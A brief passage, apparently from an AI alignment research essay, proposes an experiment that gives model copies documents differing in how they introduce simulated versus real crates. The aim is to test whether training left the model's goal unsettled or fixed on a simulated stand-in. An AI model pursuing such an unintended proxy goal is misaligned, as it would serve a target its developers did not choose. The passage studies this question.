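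The experiment could also support the view that training leaves the goal unsettled. The researchers could make several pairs of copies whose documents agree on every fact but introduce the difference between simulated and real crates in different ways. If every copy passed the repair check, but some pairs consistently preferred real crates and others consistently preferred simulated ones, the original model probably had no fixed preference between the two kinds of crate.
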